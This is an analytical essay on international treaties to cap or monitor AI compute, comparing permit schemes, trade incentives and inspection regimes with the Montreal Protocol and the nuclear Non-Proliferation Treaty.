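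The Montreal Protocol's consumption formula would not resolve conflicting trade records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If each country put its own figures into the formula, servers worth $3.2 billion would count as consumption in both. Officials would see from the discrepancy that something was wrong, but they could not tell from the formula which country's figures to believe.

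The formula also assumes that a country uses what it keeps. That is roughly true of refrigerant, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI clusters from anywhere through the cloud. NDTV cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. The formula would count those chips as Malaysia's, even though a Chinese company was using them.

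In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes that the G7 countries found an International Compute Governance Consortium, open to all states, which could gather better figures. Owners of large clusters would report the clusters' location and capacity, who was using them and for what. The consortium would also study how the distribution of compute affects poorer regions and write standards for sharing it. A later organisation might control access. CFG doesn't suggest national shares, which may be sensible while nobody knows how much compute each country has. But governments would be more reluctant to report honestly if they expected the figures to become the baseline for a cap.

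### Permits for training and for inference

In February 2026, Christoph proposed a permit scheme in which a regulator would auction permits for high-stakes training runs and independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for half the compute it used, and one with a multiplier of 2 would need permits for double the compute it used. Christoph proposed enforcing the scheme with random audits and rising penalties, and spending some of the auction money on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

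Bornstein and Bedi exempt training from their cap-and-trade scheme for inference because they fear that a general cap would harm research. Allowances would be free, partly to discourage companies from moving to countries without the scheme. Each company would receive:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP a company uses for inference, and the benchmark is an efficient amount of energy per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for companies that use clean electricity or lower it for companies that broke the rules in earlier years.

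Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing and the benchmark is one unit of energy per unit of computing, so each receives 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs 80 units of energy and sells its 20 spare allowances to its competitor, which needs 120. If both companies double their computing, each receives 200 allowances, and they can trade as before. The scheme therefore rewards efficiency but doesn't cap total inference, despite its name. A regulator who wanted a real cap would have to shrink every company's allocation whenever the total grew too large.

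Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that their scheme reduces the use of FLOP. In their model, a company chooses the amount *x* that best balances performance against cost. Without the scheme, it uses

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

where *a* is the cost of a FLOP and *k* describes how performance improves with more of them. If a company can also buy or sell permission to use a FLOP at price *b*, the amount becomes

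*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

With *k* equal to 1 and a permit price equal to the cost of a FLOP, computing use falls by about 29 per cent. This reduction comes entirely from the assumed price, because the second formula does not include the number of allowances. If the regulator issued more allowances than companies needed, the price would drop to zero and companies would use as much computing as before.

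### Too many permits

Governments handed out permits for the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, before they had reliable emissions data from each plant. In April 2006 the first verified figures showed that companies had emitted about 4 per cent less than their permits allowed. The price, then about €30 a tonne, more than halved within weeks. By late 2007 a permit from the market's first trading period cost a few cents.

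The market had a second surplus of permits after the 2008 recession reduced industrial output, and governments took years to tighten the cap. Christoph reports that emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47 per cent and concludes that a badly designed market can be repaired. Carbon permits caused only part of that fall, because governments also subsidised wind and solar power. The repairs took more than a decade, though, and a compute regulator would not have that long.

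A compute permit market would also have more trouble setting its cap than a carbon market, because demand for compute grows much faster than demand for carbon permits. The world's total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute in chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a regulator planned for 3.3-fold growth and the actual rate was 2.5-fold, after two years it would have issued 74 per cent more permits than companies needed, whereas a surplus of 4 per cent was enough to make the first European carbon market collapse.

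The European carbon market now lets companies save unused permits from one period to the next, which supports the price because a spare permit keeps its value. This does little harm for carbon, since a tonne does about the same damage whether a company emits it this year or next. But an AI developer that saved its training permits for several years could use them all on one run, larger than any the regulator had expected. A permit scheme for training would need to make permits expire quickly or limit the size of each run separately.

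### Split runs and rich buyers

Permits make it profitable to stay just below the threshold at which a run becomes high-stakes. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that wanted to use 3 × 10²⁵ could train four specialised models just below it and connect them in one product. The product might be worse than a single large model, but the developer would accept that if permits cost enough. The European carbon market has a rule for a similar problem. It covers sites whose furnaces and boilers together exceed 20 megawatts, so a company can't escape by installing many small ones. A compute regulator would need to add up every run that contributed to the same product, which is harder because the runs can be in different places.

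The parts of a training run need not be on the same company's chips. Epoch AI notes that most leading developers don't own the chips they use. If cloud companies held the permits, a developer could rent from several of them and none would see the full size of the run. The developer should therefore hold the permit, and its cloud suppliers should report their share of the work.

Auctions would tend to favour the richest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These companies could outbid universities and start-ups for permits, and might buy extra permits to keep competitors out. Some fisheries with tradable quotas limit how much one company may hold, and a compute regulator could do the same.

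Whether an allowance scheme should prevent concentration among AI companies depends on its purpose. Bornstein and Bedi want smaller companies to compete, so they would see concentration as a failure. A regulator worried about stolen weights might prefer a few well-guarded developers to many careless ones. Free allocation can also favour large companies. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, the companies that already run the most inference would get the most allowances.

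### When the buyer matters

The EPA could let one company sell CFC allowances to another because a tonne of CFCs did the same damage whichever company made it. No arms treaty allowed Russia to sell part of its warhead ceiling to a third country. A permit to train an AI model is more like a warhead ceiling than a CFC allowance, since a training run that is fairly safe at a careful developer could be dangerous at one with poor security.

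Christoph's risk multipliers are meant to fix this. Suppose a developer with a multiplier of 2 sells permits that would have covered 10²⁵ FLOP of its own training. A buyer with a multiplier of 0.5 could use them for 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the multipliers are right, total risk stays the same even though the computing quadruples.

Applying the same multiplier to runs of every size assumes that the risk from each FLOP doesn't change with the size of the run. A developer with excellent security and a good record might earn a low multiplier on models that evaluators understand. That multiplier would allow it a much larger run, producing a model nobody has evaluated. Good safeguards against theft would help little if the new model had an ability that its developer didn't anticipate. A mistake in the multiplier also matters most for the largest runs, because the developer applies the same discount to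 far more compute.

Trading could work better among developers that a regulator has already approved, with a maximum size for each run. The regulator would decide who could hold permits and what was too dangerous for anyone, and the market would divide the remaining compute. This arrangement suits permits for inference better than permits for training, especially if the purpose is to save electricity. For training, the regulator would have to do most of what an ordinary licensing office does, and the market would do little more than set a price.

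### Why there is no phase-out to zero

The end date for CFCs did not apply to every use. The Montreal Protocol does not count substances that factories use up in making other products, and companies still make more than a million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year for this purpose. The parties could set a limit of zero because the limit applied to uses that released the gases, and customers could get cooling, foam and clean circuit boards in other ways.

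A limit of zero on compute would end AI, along with the scientific and commercial work that now runs on the same chips. The schedule for HFCs is a better model because it stops above zero. Industrial countries will reduce their consumption by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045, after which the limits stay fixed. States could similarly reduce the total compute in use and then hold it at a chosen level.

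Algorithmic progress makes it hard to choose the level of a cap on compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments that wanted to hold AI's overall abilities steady would have to cut total compute by two-thirds annually. After four years, compute would be down to about 1 per cent of the baseline. By comparison, industrial countries took six and a half years to go from freezing CFCs to ending them. Weather forecasters and engineers who use the same chips would suffer most, because their programs would probably not have improved as quickly.

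Exemptions for essential uses would help these users but would be difficult to police. A CFC in an inhaler can only propel medicine, but a company with an exemption for medical research could train a large general model that people could also use to write software or plan a fraud. The exemption would have to specify what kind of model the company could train and who could use it afterwards.

States can more plausibly set a limit of zero on a particular use, as Scher and colleagues propose for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that a large part of the world's AI compute serves customers other than the leading laboratories. Much of that work could continue under such a ban, and chip makers could even expand. But a government or company that decided to break the ban would then have more chips to do it with.

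## Why states join

A cap on compute binds only the states that accept it, and a government will accept it only if it expects to do better inside the treaty than outside. In the 1980s the United States expected to gain so much from cutting CFCs that it could have justified doing so alone. Most countries decided they were better off without nuclear weapons, but many first needed a powerful ally or reassurance about their neighbours. The prospects for a compute treaty depend heavily on whether the American and Chinese governments think that racing each other endangers them both.

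### The American estimates for CFCs

In 1987 the Reagan administration was divided over CFCs, with the EPA in favor of deep cuts and the budget office against them. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes how a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The EPA's own estimates supported the same conclusion. The table gives them for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars, with the expected loss of ozone.

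| | No controls | US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if the world halved its use of CFCs. The dollar value of the benefits depends heavily on how much weight is given to people who will live a century from now. Sunstein also cites figures based on a 1997 Canadian study, which put the benefits for the whole world up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would still have gained more than six dollars for every dollar it spent by cutting CFCs on its own.

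The United States gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Sunstein therefore concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The United States still wanted a treaty because other countries' cuts would bring it another $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra cost. The EPA also expected other countries' emissions to grow, so acting alone would only have postponed the damage.

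*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a reply to a later paper by Sunstein, objects that a country's total gains and losses are a poor guide to what its government does. This mattered little for ozone because CFCs were a small part of the largest producer's revenue. Leading AI companies would have much more to lose from a cap on training, and their lobbying could outweigh even an official study finding that the United States would gain from restraint.

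### Trade bans and payments

Other countries expected to gain less from the Montreal Protocol. European governments wanted only a freeze. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had less reason to act. India and China also pointed out that countries with under a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues that an environmental treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial cuts, all at once. A treaty can easily achieve one of these by giving up another. For example, nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention because it did not require anyone to reduce emissions. The Montreal Protocol achieved all three by penalising countries that stayed out and paying poorer ones to join.

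Article 4 penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from them, and from 1993 members could not export CFCs to them. The parties later extended the import ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. Experts found this impractical because nobody could tell from a circuit board how a factory had cleaned it. A country that stayed out but could show that it obeyed the limits could ask for an exemption.

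Article 4 also removed a reason not to join. Without it, CFC producers could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members, as *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out. Members therefore had a commercial interest in enforcing the trade ban. Barrett thinks this is why outsiders believed that members would enforce it.

India, which had planned to expand its production of CFCs, at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India signed in 1992 because its potential market was shrinking and members had promised to help pay for the phase-out. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the restrictions on trade with non-members. That is a little too simple, since India was already losing potential customers, but few large countries stayed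 out long enough to suffer much.

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban would have put little pressure on other countries to join if only a few small countries had imposed it. Suppose that joining costs a country 4 units, and that losing access to the entire world market would cost it 10. If members make up 30 per cent of the market, staying out costs only 3, so the country stays out. If they make up two-thirds, staying out costs almost 7, so it joins. The Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, so no country had to accept its limits before the ban covered most of the market. Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, criticises the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, for setting its threshold for taking effect too low.

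The payments came from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in London in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The first budget was $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. (Sunstein gives an initial figure of $400 million.) The offer of additional money was aimed mainly at China, which joined in 1991, and India, which joined in 1992.

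Industrial countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007, according to Barrett. By November 2023 they had paid $5 billion, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). The budget for 2024–26 is nearly $1 billion. The committee that spends the money has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. Its decisions need a majority of each group, so the donors cannot decide alone how the money is spent.

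This was cheap for the donors. The $5 billion is about 0.14 per cent of the benefits the EPA expected for the United States alone, and adjusting for inflation since 1985 would make the share smaller.

### The nuclear bargain

Officially, the NPT's non-nuclear members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Neither offered them much. The United States had been sharing civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s, before the treaty existed, and the promise to negotiate towards disarmament had no deadline. When the Cold War ended, the Americans and Soviets still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

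In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building them. Export controls and the threat of sanctions made building them harder and riskier, while military alliances reduced the benefits of having them.

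The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia in exchange for their giving up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in the countries it dominated. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and then dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, after the United States warned that the purchase would endanger their alliance. For a country with a hostile nuclear neighbour, American protection probably mattered more than help with power stations.

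Many countries also wanted to know that their neighbours would not build a bomb. Robichaud gives the example of regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the first of these. A country that joined both its regional treaty and the NPT could show that it was not starting a local arms race.

The bargain failed where a government wanted the bomb for its own security and had no ally it trusted enough. India lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test, and refused to join a treaty that recognised China's weapons but not its own. Pakistan started its weapons programme in 1972, soon after losing a war to India, and sped it up when India tested a device in 1974. Pakistan never joined, and neither did Israel, which was surrounded by hostile states. North Korea joined but withdrew in 2003. France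 and China, which the treaty allowed to keep their weapons, waited until 1992 to join.

Some later events weakened the incentives to join. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for economic help and assurances about its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which still has not joined the NPT. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a large and useful country loses less by staying out than the treaty implies.

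### Payoffs for two countries

Suppose countries A and B can each limit their training runs or race to build the most capable AI. The table shows A's payoff in each case, in invented units, under three beliefs about what racing does. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Racing only decides who leads | Any race endangers both countries | Each racing country adds more danger |
|---|---|---|---|
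| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B does not | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B races, A does not | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 | −3 |

If racing affects only who leads, states A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same incentives, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

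The middle column subtracts 2 from both countries' payoffs if either races, to represent the chance of a disaster such as losing control of the AI. A now prefers restraint if B also holds back, because 3 is better than 2. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because −1 is better than −2. The countries could therefore settle into either restraint or a race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

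How much trust restraint requires depends on the size of the danger. If the danger costs each country *d*, holding back gains A *d* − 1 when B also holds back and costs A 1 when B races. If *p* is the probability that B will hold back, A should restrain itself when

*p*(*d* − 1) > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/*d*

A needs to be more than 50 per cent confident in B if the danger is 2, as in the table, but only 20 per cent confident if it is 5. Good monitoring helps by raising A's confidence, *p*, and evidence of danger helps by raising *d*.

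In the last column, each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by 2. A then does better by holding back even if B races, so it would hold back without a treaty.

In the middle column, restraint holds only if both countries see the danger. If A believes that any race endangers both countries but B thinks racing only decides who leads, B will race. A will expect this and race too, despite the danger it sees.

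### What governments had to believe

The United States believed that its own CFC emissions were harming its people, so it gained by cutting them whatever other states did (the last column). India did not believe this about its own emissions strongly enough to act alone, and joined for market access and funding.

The middle column better describes most NPT members. They had to believe that a bomb would bring more trouble than benefit, provided that their rivals didn't get one and, in many cases, that an ally would protect them. For the treaties on American and Soviet arsenals, each government also had to accept that its rival could still retaliate if it built a few hundred more warheads, so building them would add expense and danger without making victory possible.

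When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Robichaud quotes a recollection by the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb and that Truman would not have given up the American ones. The proposal was thorough, but that didn't help while both leaders thought they were playing the game in the first column.

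People who disagree about a compute treaty often disagree about which column applies. Scher and colleagues, who want to ban large training runs, think superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people who build it. The AI Frontiers essay against the nuclear comparison treats AI as a source of gradual economic and military advantage, which fits the first column better. American export rules, which are meant to preserve technological superiority, also fit that column.

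Even a government that fears superintelligence might not belong in the last column. If China were about to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, the United States could not make itself safe by holding back, and a second such system might not add much danger. If the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, the country that held back would also lose any advantage from building one. Governments that take the risk seriously are therefore more likely to need a treaty than the United States was in 1987.

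A Chinese state television account listed a common definition of serious risk as one of the aims of the November 2026 talks. This aim is more important than it looks, because two governments that described the same danger in the same words would have some evidence of each other's beliefs.

A treaty can also change the payoffs without changing anyone's beliefs. If a country that raced alone lost trade worth 2, its payoff in the first column would fall from 4 to 2, and it would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. *Earth stewardship* cites Montreal's trade threat as an example of an incentive that helps countries coordinate. But Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to another problem produces, at best, a coordination game, so countries can still reach the bad outcome.

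The United States already imposes part of that penalty on China. It restricts China's access to advanced chips whether or not Beijing limits its training runs, so it can't threaten to impose those restrictions if Beijing refuses. To change Beijing's choice, Washington would have to offer to relax them in return for limits on training.

### Chips for members only

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes a system based on access to chips. Governments would begin with national rules for the largest training runs, requiring risk assessments and perhaps official approval. An International AI Agency would turn these rules into common standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would then deny large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's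 standards. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together.

The Secure Chips Agreement copies Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. Belfield would introduce the chip version in stages. Companies would first register their chips, and six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, could supply enough information for a basic register. Audits and on-chip security features would follow. Suppliers would wait until these measures were in place before cutting off countries that refused to take part.

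Belfield argues that this incentive would last because chips soon become obsolete. A country that lost access to new chips could keep using its old ones, but it would fall further behind each year. There are also few enough suppliers to agree, with the main ones in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would have a reason to refuse sales to a "compute haven", a country that attracted AI developers with lax rules much as a tax haven attracts companies with low taxes.

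The joint training project offers a different incentive. Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if current trends continue, more than most countries could pay. A smaller ally that joined would get a share in a model it could not have built alone and give up very little in return.

China would be hard to persuade to join. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, and presents the Secure Chips Agreement as a way for China to regain access to chips by accepting safeguards. That offer was more attractive in September 2024, when Belfield wrote the paper, than it is now. The United States has since approved sales of fairly advanced chips to Chinese companies without any such agreement. The Chinese government has in effect turned those chips away, so it will not give up much to obtain them.

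The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It also bars members from selling AI chips, and the machines that make them, to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states, unless members banned that too. The notes suggest that members could also stop non-members from using AI models over the internet.

These steps resemble those of Article 4. Chips correspond to the CFCs themselves, and rented computing to products that contained them. A ban on software or medicines that outsiders had developed with unmonitored AI would correspond to the ban on goods made with CFCs. It would probably fail for the same reason, because customs officers could not tell how a product had been developed.

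The offer of chips is also worth less to the governments that most need persuading. Under the draft, members may use the chips for permitted work but not for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That suits a country that wants to run existing models in its hospitals and offices, but a government that wants to build the world's most capable AI would receive chips it could not use for that purpose.

### Countries that would always be buyers

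Belfield acknowledges that the Secure Chips Agreement could attract the same criticism as the NPT, that it unfairly divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The division need not be permanent, because a country refused chips could get them later by meeting the agency's standards. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy large numbers of AI chips, might resent having to satisfy other countries' inspectors. The agency's standards would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes whose members are mostly rich American allies, so many buyers would have had no part in writing them.

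Developing countries had a similar worry about ozone. India feared that it would come to depend on Western companies for substitutes, while those companies feared losing their patents. The parties responded by promising to transfer technology as well as money, so that developing countries could make the substitutes themselves. The designers of chip agreements want to avoid transferring chipmaking technology, in case a country with its own factories later leaves.

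Money could make up for some of this dependence. Belfield mentions French proposals for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and for a scheme to finance computing in poorer countries. But at $40,000 per chip, the $5 billion that the Multilateral Fund had collected by 2023 would buy 125,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of the world's current 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

A fund could still persuade many small states to join, because most of them have no large training runs to give up. It could not persuade the United States or China. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poorer ones to stop using cheap ozone-depleting chemicals, but a compute treaty has to restrain the two countries with the most compute, and nobody else could afford to pay them.

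### Making it costly to leave

Some people who study both climate and AI policy argue that a compute treaty should, from the start, put countries that stay out or leave at a disadvantage. They cite the 2015 Paris climate agreement as a warning. Shortly before signing it, India announced that it would double its coal production. Barrett told Inside Climate News that the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders". Other countries had responded very differently when India planned to expand CFC production.

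Higher penalties have drawbacks. Barrett points out that a severe threat is often less believable, because carrying it out also hurts the country that made it. Other governments may see the threat as bullying and retaliate. Countries that expect penalties may also insist on weaker limits before they join. A compute treaty with harsh penalties for leaving could therefore have fewer members, or a threshold so high that it restricts nobody.

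Cutting off chips would mainly hurt countries that import them. The United States would be harder to threaten, since its companies design most of the world's AI chips. It still depends on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, so those three suppliers could in principle do it serious harm if it withdrew. But South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. The security guarantees that helped keep South Korea from building a bomb would make it hard for either of them to refuse chips to the United States.

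## Response to a breach, and withdrawal

Losing access to new chips would weaken a country over several years, but the country could complete a forbidden training run in weeks. Other governments can stop the run only if they discover it early and have already decided how to respond.

### Inspection deadlines

The IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state already has the factories, has practised with harmless materials, and has built and tested the rest of the device. It excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb. Cochran cites the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, though it can be longer in a country where the agency has concluded there is no undeclared material. An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary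 gives goals for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

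Each detection deadline is at least as long as the slowest estimated conversion, so a fully prepared state could finish the metal parts for a weapon before inspectors noticed the material was missing. The American think tank FDD (2017) adds that the IAEA in practice gives more weight to whether a significant quantity is missing over the whole year than to prompt detection. These deadlines are tolerable because few states have made all the preparations the estimates assume.

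For compute, the closest equivalent of conversion time is the length of the training run. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and average 40 per cent of that, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Monthly inspectors would probably arrive while the run was under way. If the developer's compute doubled twice, the run would take about 7 days, and they would have only about a one in four chance of catching it in progress. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months, so two doublings take about a year. The conversion time for plutonium, by contrast, has hardly changed in decades.

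Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same 100,000 chips would reach in only seven hours, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips continuously. They might get some extra warning, because a developer first has to gather chips and data and test its code.

### Referral to the Security Council

When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, its 35-member Board of Governors can report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can order every country to impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

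North Korea has been through this process twice. In 1992 the IAEA discovered that it was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which only urged North Korea to reconsider. But direct talks with the United States led to a deal in 1994 that froze North Korea's plutonium production.

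The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the IAEA Board referred it to the UN Security Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested its first bomb. Inspectors had found the discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration in 1992, so slow detection does not explain the failure.

Iran's case was also slow, though the Council did more. An exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement on enrichment.

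On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but by the end of 2025 they had not been back to the bombed enrichment plants. The strikes had damaged Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but they also left inspectors unable to confirm what had happened to about 440 kg already enriched to 60 per cent, roughly ten significant quantities. The agency aims to check such material every month and had been unable to do so for half a year.

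Some AI strategists expect rival powers to treat each other's data centres in a similar way, with responses ranging from sabotage of training runs to military strikes. Such an attack could stop a run in progress, but it might achieve little after the run, because the owner could already have copied the weights elsewhere.

A referral to the Security Council would be no use against the United States or China, since each could veto any sanctions. Finke describes a stronger arrangement in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Finke assumes no such system will be ready, in which case cheating would harm a great power mainly by damaging its reputation.

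### The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure

The parties to the Montreal Protocol expected some countries to break the rules because they lacked money or competent officials. Under the procedure the parties adopted in 1992, a country that cannot meet its obligations can report itself, or the secretariat or another party can raise the case. The treaty's compliance committee asks the country for an explanation and usually works out a plan with it to return to compliance. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution or, as a last resort, suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled gases.

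Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it said it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and Russian companies could not afford to convert their factories. The parties required regular progress reports from Russia and, over its objections, limited its exports of CFCs largely to other former Soviet states. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, and several governments then helped pay for converting and closing factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

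The parties treated China even more gently over the illegal CFC-11. They asked for information but never formally found China in breach. Chinese officials inspected foam manufacturers, shut down illegal producers and expanded their testing of chemicals. The extra emissions from eastern China had ended by 2019.

The delay did limited damage. Six years of additional emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year would total 78,000 tonnes, or about 1.3 per cent of the CFC-11 already in the atmosphere. Gas still trapped in new foam will add to that. Each year of cheating did about as much harm as the year before, so stopping it late still prevented nearly as much harm per year as stopping it early would have.

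A patient procedure would suit some breaches of a compute treaty, such as a poor country's failure to keep its chip register up to date, but it would suit a secret training run much less well. If the resulting model gave its owner a decisive military advantage, or escaped human control, a plan for returning to compliance would come too late. Other countries would have more time if the model was only slightly better than existing ones. How urgently they would need to respond therefore depends on which side is right in the dispute about superintelligence that divides supporters and critics of the nuclear comparison.

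### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a pause between rivals is Plan A, the scenario that would also cap compute production. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announces the scenario, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

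The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause they declare their compute, allow training only in audited data centres and make AI research transparent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the governments would trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of AI chips and move them to licensed sites, where the other side would audit them. Each country would also put its newest computers on territory the other could reach, so it would risk losing them if it broke the agreement.

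Plan A expects some chips to stay hidden. It considers a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The hidden chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days, so they could easily break a limit like Scher and colleagues'. Plan A can tolerate hidden chips better because its main concern is whether a secret project could overtake the open ones, which have far more compute. It puts the secret project's chance of success below 10 per cent and argues that it would not be worth attempting.

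A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might join and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States whether or not China's secret project succeeded. This is a fair objection to the claim that cheating would be pointless, though the agreement would also slow China's own much larger declared projects. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for 80,000 Hours, report that the plan's designers give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

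### How long a pause could last

The IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its safeguards "essentially non-quantifiable". In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify deterrence for an AI pause, using Plan A as the main example. Gan asks how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly resumed development, and whether that is enough to make cheating unattractive.

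In Gan's model, one country leads the other by six months. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, while their stocks of chips double every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing work. This learning, which Gan calls diffusion, closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. It slows as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, catching up would take

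*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the initial ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research. With Gan's values, this is about 16 months. In the full model the follower's research speeds up as its chips multiply and its AI improves, so catching up takes 12 months, still twice the original lead.

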